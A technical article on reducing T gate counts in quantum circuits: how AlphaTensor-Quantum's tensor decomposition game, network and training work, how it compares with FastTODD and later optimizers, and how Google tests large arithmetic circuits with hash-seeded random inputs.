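*Lower T-count with faster algorithms* proves that this equivalence holds for a series of gates. For S gates the array is a matrix, and Heyfron and Campbell note that an algorithm by Abraham Lempel finds the shortest list for a matrix in polynomial time. T gates need a three-dimensional array, which makes the problem NP-hard.

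### The controlled-controlled-Z gate in full

A CCZ is a Toffoli without its two Hadamards, so it has the same seven parities as the Toffoli formula in the previous section. They become these vectors:

100, 010, 001, 110, 101, 011, 111

An entry of the tensor is 1 if an odd number of the vectors have a 1 in every position given by the entry's indices, and 0 otherwise.

| Qubits the entry names | Number of entries | Example | Vectors that contribute | Sum modulo 2 |
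|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3 | (1, 1, 1) | 100, 110, 101, 111 | 0 |
| Two | 18 | (1, 1, 2) | 110, 111 | 0 |
| All three | 6 | (1, 2, 3) | 111 | 1 |

Only the six entries that involve all three qubits are nonzero, one for each ordering of 1, 2 and 3. This is the tensor of the single term 4xyz, with no separate T or controlled-S gates. Three of the seven parities have a minus sign in the formula, so each needs an inverse T gate. The tensor doesn't record the sign, because a T gate and its inverse differ only by an S gate.

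The seven vectors are all the nonzero combinations of 100, 010 and 001. Khoruzhii, Gelß and Pokutta (2026) point out in *Tensor Decomposition for Non-Clifford Gate Minimization* that any three independent vectors among the seven generate the rest, so 28 different triples describe the same gate.

A new decomposition can use fewer vectors than merging leaves. For example, take two CCZ gates, one acting on x, y and z and the other on x, y and w. They have 14 vectors between them, but both lists include x, y and x⊕y, so merging removes three pairs and leaves eight vectors, all different. When x and y are both 1, the two gates together flip the sign only if exactly one of z and w is 1. A single CCZ on x, y and z⊕w does the same with seven vectors. These seven can replace the eight because the two sets together make up all 15 parities of four bits, whose T gates cancel as in the TODD example.

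### The game

AlphaTensor-Quantum looks for a short list of vectors by playing a single-player game named TensorGame. The position consists of the remaining tensor and the moves so far. In each move, the player chooses a vector u and subtracts u⊗u⊗u from the remaining tensor, which in arithmetic modulo 2 means flipping every bit where u⊗u⊗u has a 1. The player loses one point per move. The game ends when the tensor is all zeros, and the chosen vectors then form a decomposition of the original tensor. Any finished game therefore gives a correct decomposition, although poor play can use more T gates than necessary.

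A game that hasn't reached zero after 250 moves fails and takes an extra penalty. Heyfron and Campbell cite a proof that n qubits never need more than about n²/2 T gates, which is about 1,800 for 60 qubits. So the 250-move limit relies on useful circuits having far more structure than random ones.

The game is hard because a position can look worse while the player is making progress. The CCZ tensor starts with six 1s, and every possible first move increases that number. One way to solve it is to play 100, 010, 001, 110, 101, 111 and 011, which takes the number of 1s from 6 to 7, 8, 9, 13, 19, 8 and finally 0.

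TODD has a similar problem when it edits an existing list. Khoruzhii and colleagues note that it is greedy, so its result depends heavily on the list it starts from. Fisher, Khrulkov and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM-Guided Evolutionary Search for Algebraic T-Count Optimization* that an optimizer in this family can end with fewer T gates if it takes the smallest available reduction at each step rather than the largest. AlphaTensor-Quantum instead starts with an empty list and plans several moves ahead.

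AlphaTensor plays a similar game with larger moves. *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (2022) describes its search for short decompositions of the tensor that represents matrix multiplication. Each move consists of three vectors, because the two input matrices and the output play different roles. If each vector has N bits, there are 2^(3N) possible moves. AlphaTensor-Quantum chooses only one vector per move, because a signature tensor is symmetric and a T gate corresponds to the same vector used three times. This reduces the number of possible moves to 2^N, which is 8 instead of 512 for three qubits, and about 10^18 instead of about 10^54 for 60 qubits. That is still far too many to list, but the reduction let Ruiz and colleagues handle tensors of up to 72 qubits.

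### Rewards for gadgets

The tensor counts every T gate equally, so it can't on its own represent the savings from gadgets, which let a Toffoli count as two T gates instead of seven. The magic state for a Toffoli can also produce a controlled-S gate, which then counts as two T gates instead of three. Ruiz and colleagues build these savings into the scoring.

After each move, the game checks whether the last seven moves follow the pattern

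a, b, c, a⊕b, a⊕c, a⊕b⊕c, b⊕c

where a, b and c are independent vectors. If they do, the moves amount to a Toffoli, up to Clifford gates. The first six have cost one point each, and the seventh earns four points instead of costing one, so the total is −6 + 4 = −2. For a controlled-S, the pattern is a, b, a⊕b. The third move is free, so the total is −1 − 1 + 0 = −2. The solution to the CCZ tensor above follows the Toffoli pattern, so it scores −2 with gadgets and −7 without them.

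The T gates in the middle block commute, so the circuit allows the seven vectors in any order, but the game fixes the order because each move can belong to only one gadget. If a⊕b came third, the first three moves would count as a controlled-S and the player could never complete the Toffoli. A fixed pattern is also easier for the network to learn.

The network gets no description of gadgets and learns about them only from its rewards and training examples. With gadgets, the shortest list of vectors doesn't always give the fewest T gates. One benchmark circuit multiplies in a finite field of 16 elements, a small number system of a kind used in cryptography. Without gadgets, AlphaTensor-Quantum finds a list of 39 vectors for this circuit. With gadgets, it finds nine Toffolis, which take 63 vectors but count as only 18 T gates.

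Finite-field multiplication proved especially hard to optimize, so Ruiz and colleagues changed the game's rules for those circuits. Whenever the network plays three independent vectors in a row, the game automatically adds the other four vectors needed to complete a Toffoli gate.

The bonus depends on how the hardware makes its magic states. On a machine where a Toffoli takes four T gates, the seventh move should earn two points instead of four, and a different circuit might be best.

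### The network and the tree search

The network takes as input the remaining tensor, the last 20 moves and a number showing how much of the 250-move limit the game has used. It outputs a probability distribution over possible next moves and a forecast of the total reward from there to the end of the game. A 60-qubit tensor has about 10^18 possible moves, too many to list individually, so the network generates each move's vector ten bits at a time, basing each chunk on the ones before it.

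Between input and output, the network has four layers that use attention, the operation with which transformers relate different parts of their input. To save time, each layer relates entries only along the rows and then along the columns of a grid. A signature tensor stays the same if two of its indices trade places, but this row-and-column processing doesn't preserve the symmetry. After each attention step, a symmetrization layer therefore mixes the grid X with its mirror image Xᵀ:

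X ← β ⊙ X + (1 − β) ⊙ Xᵀ

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. If β is ½ everywhere, the result is a plain average and is exactly symmetric. Letting the network learn a separate β for each entry sacrificed exact symmetry but worked slightly better.

Ruiz and colleagues compared network designs on 30-qubit tensors, using a network of about 133 million parameters. Their design completed 11.4 training steps per second, while AlphaTensor's completed about six. Without the symmetrization layers, their network ran at almost the same speed but learned much less well. AlphaTensor's design learned almost as well as theirs when given more time, but it had memory problems on larger tensors.

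The program doesn't simply play the move the network rates highest. Before each move it explores possible continuations 800 times with Monte Carlo tree search, the method AlphaZero uses for board games. Each exploration starts at the current position s and repeatedly takes the move a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c(s) · π(s, a) · √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

Here Q is the estimated reward after the move, π is the probability from the network, N is the number of times the search has tried the move, and c controls how much the search explores. The second term shrinks as N(s, a) grows, so the search shifts from moves it has tried often to moves it has tried less. When the search reaches a new position, the network generates a sample of moves and predicts the reward, and the search uses that prediction to update Q along the path. After 800 explorations, the program picks a move at random,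 with a higher chance for the moves the search visited most.

Looking ahead is particularly important for gadgets, because the first six moves of a Toffoli gadget each lose a point and only the seventh gains points.

### Training

An untrained network would have little chance of finding a complete decomposition, let alone seven moves in the gadget order. Ruiz and colleagues therefore start its training with worked examples, which they can make because building a tensor from known vectors is easier than decomposing one. They pick up to 125 random vectors, in which three-quarters of the bits are 0 on average, and add up their cubes. The network gets the resulting tensor as a problem and the vectors as a solution, though not necessarily the shortest one. They generate 5 million such examples for each experiment and insert at least one gadget into about 90% of them.

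The network learns to imitate these examples and also learns from games on the circuits it has to optimize. Before each game, the program applies one of 50,000 random changes of basis, which replace each qubit's value with a parity of several qubits' values. This gives the network a different tensor to practice on, but the number of T gates stays the same because CNOT gates can make the change. The program also creates new games by reordering the moves in finished ones, which is valid because the order doesn't affect the sum.

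Training runs on TPUs, Google's chips for machine learning. A 256-core TPU updates the network, usually for about a million steps, while around 3,600 other TPUs play games to generate its training data. For the standard benchmark circuits, Ruiz and colleagues doubled the number of TPUs playing games. Optimizing Cuccaro's adders took about eight hours. The most demanding experiment, on 72-qubit tensors, ran at about two steps per second, so a million steps would take nearly six days.

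AlphaTensor-Quantum uses a separate network for each application, such as addition or finite-field multiplication. Each network trains on the same tensors it has to decompose, so training is part of the search.

*Reusability Report* (Zen, Nägele and Marquardt, 2025) examined the code that DeepMind released. The code for AlphaZero and AlphaTensor isn't public, so the released version uses an open search library. By default it runs 80 explorations per move instead of 800. Its time per training step grows exponentially with the number of qubits, which Zen and colleagues attribute to the growing number of possible moves. The original program considers only a sample of the moves at each position, and Ruiz and colleagues expect the computation it needs to grow roughly with the cube of the number of qubits.

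### Checking the answer and rebuilding the circuit

Ruiz and colleagues check a decomposition by adding up the cubes of its vectors and comparing the sum with the original tensor. This simple check is exact and covers every input.

Converting a circuit to a tensor leaves more room for error. Where practical, the AlphaTensor-Quantum researchers checked each step with feynver, a tool that tries to prove two circuits equal. Feynver is slow on large circuits and sometimes can't decide either way. The researchers also assumed that every measurement introduced by replacing a Hadamard returns 0, which let them leave out the corrections for a result of 1. Those corrections are easy to construct and contain no T gates.

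A program turns each vector back into gates by using CNOTs to collect the parity on one qubit, applying a T gate and running the CNOTs in reverse. Seven vectors that form a gadget become a single Toffoli with Clifford gates around it. The tensor doesn't record Clifford gates, so the program then adds the ones needed to match the original operation exactly. Ruiz and colleagues released code for this conversion, but they published their results as gate counts rather than finished circuits.

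### What the game leaves out

The game doesn't penalize CNOT gates, however many a decomposition needs. Heyfron and Campbell had already found that lowering the T-count often raises the CNOT count. Khoruzhii and colleagues report a total of 52,391 CNOTs for AlphaTensor-Quantum's versions of 25 benchmark circuits. Their own versions, also optimized for CNOTs, use 17,256, with no more Toffolis in any circuit. If a T gate takes as many resources as a hundred CNOTs, 52,391 CNOTs take as many as about 520 T gates.

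The game also has no penalty for extra qubits, although each internal Hadamard adds one. One benchmark circuit, a NOT gate with ten controls, starts with 32 Toffolis on 19 qubits. AlphaTensor-Quantum halves the Toffolis to 16 but works on a version with 50 qubits. The number of Toffolis times the number of qubits therefore rises from 608 to 800, unless some ancillas can share a qubit.

The score also doesn't depend on circuit depth (the number of steps when gates run in parallel) or on which qubits are neighbors on the chip. Ruiz and colleagues suggest adding such factors to the reward or allowing approximate circuits, but they haven't tried either. For now, the tensor has to reach exactly zero, so a game that ends with one CCZ left over fails even if the three qubits are almost never all 1 when the circuit runs.

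AlphaTensor-Quantum can change a circuit's algorithm only if the new algorithm corresponds to another decomposition of the same tensor. Some large changes meet this condition, including a switch from schoolbook multiplication in finite fields to a method with far fewer multiplications. But two circuits for the same function can have different numbers of internal Hadamards and so produce tensors of different sizes, and no sequence of moves in the game turns one of these circuits into the other.

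These limits apply even to provably optimal results. For circuits of up to 20 T gates, Ruiz and colleagues used a theorem prover to show that no shorter list of vectors gives the same tensor. The proofs don't rule out a different circuit for the same function whose tensor has a shorter list.

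## What AlphaTensor-Quantum achieved and how well it transfers

Ruiz and colleagues tested AlphaTensor-Quantum on 35 benchmark circuits, mostly adders, multipliers and NOT gates with several controls. They posted the results in 2024, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published them in March 2025. The earlier optimizers don't use gadgets, so the fair comparison is with AlphaTensor-Quantum without them.

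### The benchmark without gadgets

Of the 35 circuits, 28 were small enough to optimize whole. AlphaTensor-Quantum beat the best earlier T-count on 17 of them and matched it on the other 11. The remaining seven exceeded the 60-qubit limit, so the researchers split them into pieces. AlphaTensor-Quantum beat the best earlier T-count on two of these, matched it on one and did worse on four, including the 8-bit adder, which it left with 139 T gates compared with 129 for TODD.

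The splitting probably caused most of these losses. Ruiz and colleagues report that AlphaTensor-Quantum beat the earlier methods on individual pieces. Splitting can add T gates even to a small circuit. *Exact T-counts of CCZ layers from an isotropy bound* (2026) describes a version of TODD that cuts a five-qubit circuit called Mod 5₄ into two blocks and ends with eight T gates, although the optimum for the whole circuit is seven.

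One of the four losses is based on a doubtful figure. For a circuit called Grover₅, the table lists 44 T gates for TODD and 152 for AlphaTensor-Quantum. But Vivien Vandaele's *Lower T-count with faster algorithms* reports 144 for TODD on a circuit of the same name.

AlphaTensor-Quantum's savings varied widely across the 17 circuits it improved. On the eight that multiply in finite fields, it removed up to 45% of the T gates that earlier optimizers had left. On the other nine, it removed between one and four, and on six of those exactly one.

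A short algebraic argument explains the savings of one T gate. In a block made only of CCZ gates, the tensor has 1s only in entries indexed by three different qubits. If a list of vectors for such a tensor has even length, XORing one of the vectors into every vector on the list leaves the tensor unchanged. The chosen vector becomes zero, so its T gate disappears. The earlier records on the six circuits were all even: 20, 24, 34, 40, 72 and 84.

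AlphaTensor-Quantum sometimes missed this saving. It ended with 104 and 196 T gates on two of the multipliers, and Vandaele points out that FastTODD is certain to lower even-numbered counts like these.

### The benchmark with gadgets

If each Toffoli counts as two T gates, the natural baseline is the original circuits counted the same way. By this measure, AlphaTensor-Quantum lowered the count on 33 of the 35 circuits and roughly halved it on many of them. The count for the largest multiplier fell from 200 to 92. The two exceptions are carry-lookahead circuits, a fast type of adder, that Ruiz and colleagues had split. Their counts rose from 68 to 94 and from 118 to 122.

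Vandaele leaves gadgets out of the comparison with AlphaTensor-Quantum because they can increase the number of noisy magic states needed on some machines. Certain protocols distil the magic states for a block of CCZ gates in one step, using about six noisy magic states per CCZ, compared with about 12 for the gadget that uses four T gates.

### Karatsuba's method from a schoolbook circuit

The finite-field multipliers are AlphaTensor-Quantum's best-known result. An element of a field with 2^m elements is a string of m bits, which are the coefficients of a polynomial. To multiply two elements, a circuit multiplies the polynomials modulo 2 and then reduces the result to m bits. The reduction uses only XORs, which are CNOTs on a quantum computer, so only products of two bits need Toffolis. The schoolbook method multiplies every bit of one element by every bit of the other, so it takes m² Toffolis.

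For two bits, the polynomials are a₀ + a₁t and b₀ + b₁t, and their product is

a₀b₀ + (a₀b₁ ⊕ a₁b₀)t + a₁b₁t²

This contains four bit products. Karatsuba's method, which dates from the 1960s, gets the middle coefficient from a single new product and the two outer ones:

a₀b₁ ⊕ a₁b₀ = (a₀ ⊕ a₁)(b₀ ⊕ b₁) ⊕ a₀b₀ ⊕ a₁b₁

For example, (1 + t) times t can be computed with three multiplications instead of four. The constant terms multiply to 1·0 = 0, the coefficients of t multiply to 1·1 = 1, and the sums of each factor's coefficients multiply to (1 ⊕ 1)(0 ⊕ 1) = 0. The middle coefficient is the XOR of these three products, 0 ⊕ 0 ⊕ 1 = 1, so the answer is t + t².

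For longer strings, the method cuts each one in half and applies the same formula recursively to the halves. Doubling the length triples the number of Toffolis instead of quadrupling it, so the total grows as m^(log₂ 3), or about m^1.58.

Ruiz and colleagues gave AlphaTensor-Quantum the schoolbook circuits to optimize. The table compares its Toffoli counts with those of a version of Karatsuba's method that Vandaele derived by hand for quantum circuits, and with those of the best known constructions for these sizes. Khoruzhii and colleagues say nobody has improved those constructions since 2009.

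| Bits | Schoolbook | AlphaTensor-Quantum | Karatsuba by hand | Best known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 9 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 16 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 5 | 25 | 13 | 14 | 13 |
| 6 | 36 | 18 | 18 | 15 |
| 7 | 49 | 22 | 23 | 22 |
| 8 | 64 | 29 | 27 | 24 |
| 9 | 81 | 35 | 38 | 30 |
| 10 | 100 | 46 | 42 | 33 |

Ruiz and colleagues conclude that the program found an algorithm with the same complexity as Karatsuba's. The match is only approximate, since its counts grow roughly as m^1.7 between 2 and 10 bits. Nine separate circuits can't establish how the count grows for every m, and the program doesn't produce a method for building the next size. Vandaele's formula provides one, and it gives a 512-bit multiplier with 19,683 Toffolis.

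AlphaTensor-Quantum's algorithm is better described as a rediscovery than as new. The mathematics is old, and better classical methods exist. The 2024 preprint claims that, to its authors' knowledge, nobody had discussed a quantum circuit for finite-field multiplication that needs fewer than on the order of m² Toffolis. However, Iggy van Hoof's *Space-efficient quantum multiplication of polynomials for binary finite fields* (2019) had already described such a circuit, built from Karatsuba's method. The rediscovery is still impressive because the network had no description of Karatsuba's method to work from, only tensors and the game's rewards.

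### Adders and chemistry circuits

For the practical applications, Ruiz and colleagues chose circuits that people had already optimized well. They removed the savings from measurement-based uncomputation (the technique behind Gidney's temporary AND), built every Toffoli from seven T gates, and ran AlphaTensor-Quantum on the result.

AlphaTensor-Quantum halved the Toffoli count of Cuccaro's adders for 3 to 10 bits, matching Gidney's count. Such adders are building blocks of Shor's algorithm. The Toffoli that computes a carry and the one that clears it have the same two controls, so once ancillas replace the Hadamards, the two become CCZ gates that can merge into one. The network was not given a description of Gidney's trick, but the circuit already contained the measurements that the trick relies on, because replacing each Hadamard adds a measurement.

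AlphaTensor-Quantum also matched the best designs for two other components. One applies the same small rotation to many qubits by counting how many of them are 1. The other, unary iteration, uses a number held in a few qubits to select one of 8, 16 or 32 operations. The largest of these circuits had 72 qubits.

The chemistry test used part of the step that Lee and colleagues' 2020 FeMoco algorithm repeats many times. AlphaTensor-Quantum matched the published T-count at every size tried, but the circuits covered at most 10 spin-orbitals, while the 54-orbital model of FeMoco has 108.

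So the program matched the best human designs in these applications but did not improve on any of them. Ruiz and colleagues suggest that the designs may be optimal, since very different techniques reach the same counts. Khoruzhii and colleagues provide some support for this, as their method matched AlphaTensor-Quantum on its 35 application circuits in under a minute each, and a longer search found nothing better.

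Agreement between optimizers is weak evidence, however. *Nontrivial multi-product commutation relation toward reducing T-count in sequential Pauli-based computation* (2025) tests optimizers on deliberately lengthened circuits. FastTODD and three other programs removed no T gates, while the paper's own optimizer reduced the T-count to about what it was before the circuits were lengthened.

### An independent test

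In 2025, Zen and colleagues tried to reproduce the results with the code DeepMind released. The code came with tensors for only three circuits: Mod 5₄ and two versions of a NOT gate with three controls, called NC Toff₃ and Barenco Toff₃. They couldn't attempt the rest of the benchmark because the release included neither a program for making tensors nor the exact settings for each experiment.

Without gadgets, they reproduced the published T-counts on all three circuits after 2 to 19 minutes of training on one graphics processor. With gadgets, they matched the published count only on Mod 5₄. The other two circuits needed 12 T gates instead of 4, barely below the 13 needed without gadgets, so the network had learned to use gadgets very little. Doubling the batch size (the number of examples per training step) and the number of explorations per move lowered the counts to 8 and 10.

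These failures don't show that the published figures are wrong. The released code runs a tenth as many explorations per move as the original and uses a batch size of 128 instead of 2,048. The original settings ran out of memory. DeepMind also trained its network on a family of related circuits at once, while Zen and colleagues used one circuit at a time.

They then tested whether a network could learn the task once and apply it to circuits it hadn't trained on. They trained agents on random circuits of 5 to 8 qubits, on synthetic examples with known solutions, or on both. Each agent then optimized 1,000 new random circuits of each size. For comparison, they ran PyZX followed by TODD.

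The agent trained on both kinds of data had a lower average T-count than PyZX and TODD overall, but its lead shrank as circuits grew. All the agents beat PyZX and TODD on 5 and 6 qubits. On 7 qubits, only the agent trained on both kinds of data stayed ahead. On 8 qubits, all the agents were worse on average, with a lower T-count on only about 23% of circuits. The agents could use gadgets in this test, which gave them an advantage over TODD, but the trend was similar without gadgets.

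The three benchmark circuits, which these agents had never seen, gave a surprising result. The table shows T-counts with gadgets.

| Circuit | Published | Trained on this circuit | General agent, synthetic examples only | General agent, examples and random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mod 5₄ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| NC Toff₃ | 4 | 12 | 4 | 14 |
| Barenco Toff₃ | 4 | 12 | 4 | 12 |

The agent trained only on synthetic examples matched every published figure and did better than networks trained on the circuits themselves. A plausible reason is that most synthetic examples contain gadgets, while random circuits seldom contain a complete Toffoli. The agent with the best average on random circuits was therefore a poor choice for structured ones.

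A trained agent takes about 20 seconds per circuit, far less time than training a new one. PyZX and TODD take about 0.06 seconds on 15 qubits. Zen and colleagues conclude that the original approach is worth its computing time only for components that many applications will reuse. Nobody has yet shown that a general agent works on the larger benchmarks, which have 40 to 60 qubits.

### FastTODD

Vandaele's FastTODD (July 2024) needs no training. It edits a list of vectors as TODD does but reuses much of the linear algebra between candidate edits. For n qubits and m T gates, this lowers the worst-case number of steps from order n³m⁵ to order n⁴m³. On the 8-bit adder, Vandaele measured 5,580 seconds for TODD and one second for FastTODD. FastTODD's circuit also had fewer T gates, 119 instead of 128.

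FastTODD and AlphaTensor-Quantum reached the same T-count on 18 of the 26 benchmark circuits that aren't finite-field multipliers. AlphaTensor-Quantum did better on one, the smallest of three circuits for a Hamming error-correcting code. FastTODD did better on seven, the same seven that DeepMind's researchers had to split. FastTODD processed each one whole, finishing five in under 45 seconds. It was still running on the other two when Vandaele stopped it after a day.

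AlphaTensor-Quantum did better on the multipliers, however. Starting from the schoolbook circuit for 10 bits, FastTODD got down to 315 T gates, while AlphaTensor-Quantum reached 196. FastTODD's edits never turned the schoolbook method into anything like Karatsuba's. When Vandaele gave it the hand-derived Karatsuba circuit, it reached 207. Vandaele therefore describes the two programs as complementary, with AlphaTensor-Quantum suited to finding very different circuits and FastTODD to improving ones that are already good. FastTODD can also work on circuits far too large for AlphaTensor-Quantum's network, including the 512-bit multiplier.

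### Who holds the records now

The method of Khoruzhii and colleagues (2026) searches directly for circuits with fewer Toffolis, also without a neural network. It first tries replacing one qubit's value with its XOR with another's, and keeps the change if it leaves fewer CCZ gates. It then groups CCZ gates that share a parity and rewrites each group with as few gates as possible. The third stage, flip graph search, walks randomly between equally long solutions to look for a shorter one.

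This method matched AlphaTensor-Quantum's Toffoli counts on the other benchmark circuits outside the finite fields and improved the counts for all seven that had been too large to run whole. The T count including gadgets fell from 94 to 54 for the 8-bit adder, and to 48 for the adder whose count had risen from 68 to 94. Most circuits took less than a minute on one processor, although Mod-Adder₁₀₂₄ took over four hours. The method also needs fewer Toffolis than AlphaTensor-Quantum for multipliers of 6, 8, 9 and 10 bits, but the 2009 constructions are still better for 8, 9 and 10 bits.

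Khoruzhii and colleagues also used their Toffoli solutions as starting points for TODD, which gave several new records for plain T-count. VarTODD, a program by Fisher and colleagues, set other T-count records. It keeps FastTODD's edits, but a language model writes the code that selects which ones to make.

The table lists every benchmark circuit on which AlphaTensor-Quantum and FastTODD differ, without gadgets. FastTODD's figures for the multipliers start from the Karatsuba circuit.

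| Circuit | Earlier record | AlphaTensor-Quantum | FastTODD | Lowest | Found by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit adder | 129 | 139 | 119 | 117 | Flip graph and TODD |
| Grover₅ | 44 (doubtful) | 152 | 143 | 143 | FastTODD |
| Hamming₁₅, low | 75 | 73 | 77 | 73 | AlphaTensor-Quantum |
| Hamming₁₅, medium | 156 | 156 | 137 | 135 | VarTODD |
| Hamming₁₅, high | 787 | 773 | 643 | 631 | VarTODD |
| Mod-Adder₁₀₂₄ | 798 | 762 | 575 | 573 | Flip graph and TODD |
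| QCLA-Adder₁₀ | 116 | 135 | 107 | 107 | FastTODD |
| QCLA-Mod₇ | 165 | 199 | 161 | 153 | Flip graph and TODD |
| 3-bit multiplier | 31 | 29 | 23 | 23 | FastTODD |
| 4-bit multiplier | 47 | 39 | 43 | 39 | AlphaTensor-Quantum |
| 5-bit multiplier | 84 | 59 | 61 | 49 | VarTODD |
| 6-bit multiplier | 118 | 77 | 83 | 77 | AlphaTensor-Quantum |
| 7-bit multiplier | 167 | 104 | 111 | 101 | Flip graph and TODD; VarTODD |
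| 8-bit multiplier | 214 | 123 | 135 | 123 | AlphaTensor-Quantum |
| 9-bit multiplier | 295 | 161 | 185 | 139 | VarTODD |
| 10-bit multiplier | 350 | 196 | 207 | 157 | VarTODD |

Excluding the doubtful Grover₅ figure, AlphaTensor-Quantum's T-count is still the lowest or tied for lowest on 23 of the 35 circuits. Most of those are small circuits on which several methods reach the same count. The least certain result is the T-count of 23 for the 3-bit multiplier, because neither of the 2026 studies got below 27 in its own runs.

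Other recent work starts from the logic a circuit has to compute rather than from existing gates. *Quantum Circuit Synthesis Using an Exact T Library* (2026) precomputes implementations with the fewest possible T gates for logical functions of up to seven variables, then assembles larger circuits from them. On a separate set of arithmetic benchmarks, its circuits used up to 14.3% fewer T gates than those from earlier methods that start from the same kind of logic network.

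## Testing circuits too large to simulate: Google's test program and the ecdsa.fail contest

Optimizers that apply rewrite rules preserve what a circuit computes, as does AlphaTensor-Quantum. When a language model replaces a circuit's whole algorithm or leaves out gates that rarely affect the result, the new circuit is not guaranteed to compute the same thing, so each one has to be tested.

Checking whether a new circuit performs the intended operation is QMA-complete for general circuits. In *Leveraging verifiable structure in quantum circuits to find more efficient compilations*, Khattar and colleagues at Google put the practical limit for this check on an ordinary computer at roughly 40 qubits, where a state already has about a trillion amplitudes. Many of the circuits in this section have more than a thousand qubits.

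Restricting what the circuits may contain gets around this problem. In many quantum algorithms, the parts that use the most resources only do arithmetic or look up data. Their inputs are in superposition, but the interference that makes the algorithm work happens elsewhere.

### Kickmix circuits

Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, define a class of circuits for such tasks and name them "kickmix" circuits. They allow three kinds of operation:

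- reversible classical gates, such as NOT, CNOT and Toffoli, which turn one string of bits into another
- phase gates, such as Z and controlled-Z, which leave the bits alone and multiply the amplitude
- measurement-based uncomputation, as in Gidney's temporary AND

A Hadamard gate may appear only as part of this uncomputation. Toffoli and Hadamard gates together are universal for quantum computation, so allowing Hadamard gates elsewhere would bring back the original simulation problem.

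None of the permitted operations turns a single bit string into a superposition of several, so a run that starts with one bit string always has exactly one bit string and one phase. A simulator therefore only needs to store one bit per qubit and the phase, and update them at each gate. For 1,200 qubits, it stores 1,200 bits and a phase instead of 2^1200 amplitudes. Its running time is proportional to the number of gates. With Google's software, Khattar and colleagues built a circuit of 86 million gates in under five seconds on one processor core and ran 102,400 tests of a large decoder in 150 seconds.

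Testing one string at a time is enough because quantum circuits are linear. If a circuit takes every string x to the right output with the right phase, it also takes any superposition of those strings to the right superposition of outputs. The test must also check the phase because interference later in the algorithm depends on it.

### How a random sign exposes an uncleared ancilla

When x and y are both 1 in the temporary AND, the ancilla also holds 1. The simulator imitates the measurement by drawing a random bit b and multiplying the phase by (−1)^(ab), where a is the ancilla's value. It then sets the ancilla to 0. In this case, if b is 1, the phase changes sign and the circuit's controlled-Z gate changes it back, so every run ends with the right phase.

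If the designer forgot the controlled-Z, half of the runs where x and y are both 1 would end with the wrong sign. On random inputs that is one run in eight, so the circuit would have about a one in 600,000 chance of passing 100 tests.

The same rule applies to a plain reset, which a circuit should use only on ancillas that are already back at 0. If the ancilla still holds 1, the simulator flips the sign at random, so a circuit can't save gates by throwing away values it should have uncomputed. Each test checks that the outputs are correct, the ancillas are back at 0, and the phase is right.

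This kind of simulation can also reveal mistakes in human designs. *Validation of Quantum Elliptic Curve Point Addition Circuits* (2025) reports that classical simulation and unit tests exposed four inconsistencies in earlier work.

### What a clean set of tests proves

A circuit with hundreds of input bits has too many inputs to test them all. Testing a random sample puts an upper limit on the failure rate ε, the probability that a randomly drawn test fails. Khattar and colleagues prove that the circuit's output state is then within a trace distance of 2√ε of the ideal state, which means the probability of any measurement outcome differs by at most 2√ε between the two.

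The proof splits the superposition into the inputs that the circuit handles correctly and those that it doesn't. The ideal circuit and the actual one produce the same output from the first part. The failing inputs have a total probability of ε, and probabilities are squared amplitudes, so the second part is a vector of length √ε. Each circuit turns it into another vector of length √ε, and these two vectors are at most 2√ε apart, which happens when they point in opposite directions.

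The number of tests determines how small ε must be. A circuit with failure rate ε passes N independent tests with probability (1 − ε)^N. Setting this equal to 2^(−128) and solving for ε gives

ε ≈ 128 ln 2 / N ≈ 88.7 / N

For N = 10,240, a circuit that passes every test fails on less than 0.87% of inputs, with confidence 1 − 2^(−128). The trace distance is then at most 2√0.0087, or about 0.19, so an outcome that should have a probability of 50% could have a probability anywhere from 31% to 69%.

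| Tests passed | Failure rate at most | Trace distance at most |
|---|---|---|
| 9,024 | 0.98% | 0.20 |
| 10,240 | 0.87% | 0.19 |
| 102,400 | 0.087% | 0.059 |
| 1,024,000 | 0.0087% | 0.019 |

Because of the square root, ten times as many tests reduce the possible error only by a factor of about three.

### Drawing the tests from the circuit itself

Google's program derives the test inputs from the circuit file itself, using the Fiat–Shamir heuristic, a standard technique in cryptography. It puts the file through a hash function, which turns any file into a random-looking string, and uses the result to seed the generator that picks the inputs. Changing one byte of the file produces an unrelated set of tests. Designers can't know the tests until the circuit is fixed, so an agent can't build a circuit that works only on those inputs, as it could if they were fixed and public. Anyone who has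 the file can still reproduce the tests, which outsiders couldn't do if the inputs were secret.

Designers can still get a new set of tests for the same circuit by adding two NOT gates in a row, which cancel out but change the hash. The confidence level therefore has to be extremely high. At an ordinary 95%, the bound on ε would be about 3/N instead of 88.7/N, but a designer could get a circuit that exceeds the bound to pass by trying a few dozen variants. A circuit that fails on 1% of inputs would need about 2^130 variants to pass 9,024 tests, which is too many to try, though circuits with lower failure rates need far fewer.

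### When the tests sample the wrong inputs

The 2√ε bound holds only if the tests draw each input with the probability it has in the algorithm. *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) shows how this condition can fail in Shor's algorithm for breaking elliptic-curve cryptography. The algorithm repeatedly adds points on a curve with about 2^256 points, and the tests draw points at random from the whole curve. But before the first addition, the register holds one of only 65,536 points. A circuit could fail on all of these, and random tests would almost certainly not detect it.

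The curve's zero point is one input the circuits don't support. A random test has about one chance in 2^256 of drawing it, but in one version of the algorithm it appears in the first addition about one time in 65,536.

Errors can also build up over repeated additions. Babbush and colleagues argue that Shor's algorithm tolerates a small share of wrong values, so that if 1% of points are in the wrong place, it fails at most 1% of the time. The general bound is weaker and allows a shift of 20 percentage points at that rate. Long and colleagues extend the general bound to a sequence of additions by summing 2√ε over the additions, where ε is the failure rate of each one. For 28 additions at 1% each, the sum is 5.6, which guarantees nothing because trace distance never exceeds 1. Reducing the sum to 0.1 would require a failure rate of about three in a million per addition. Real errors may add up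 much more slowly, but the tests don't establish that.

### Google's hidden circuits

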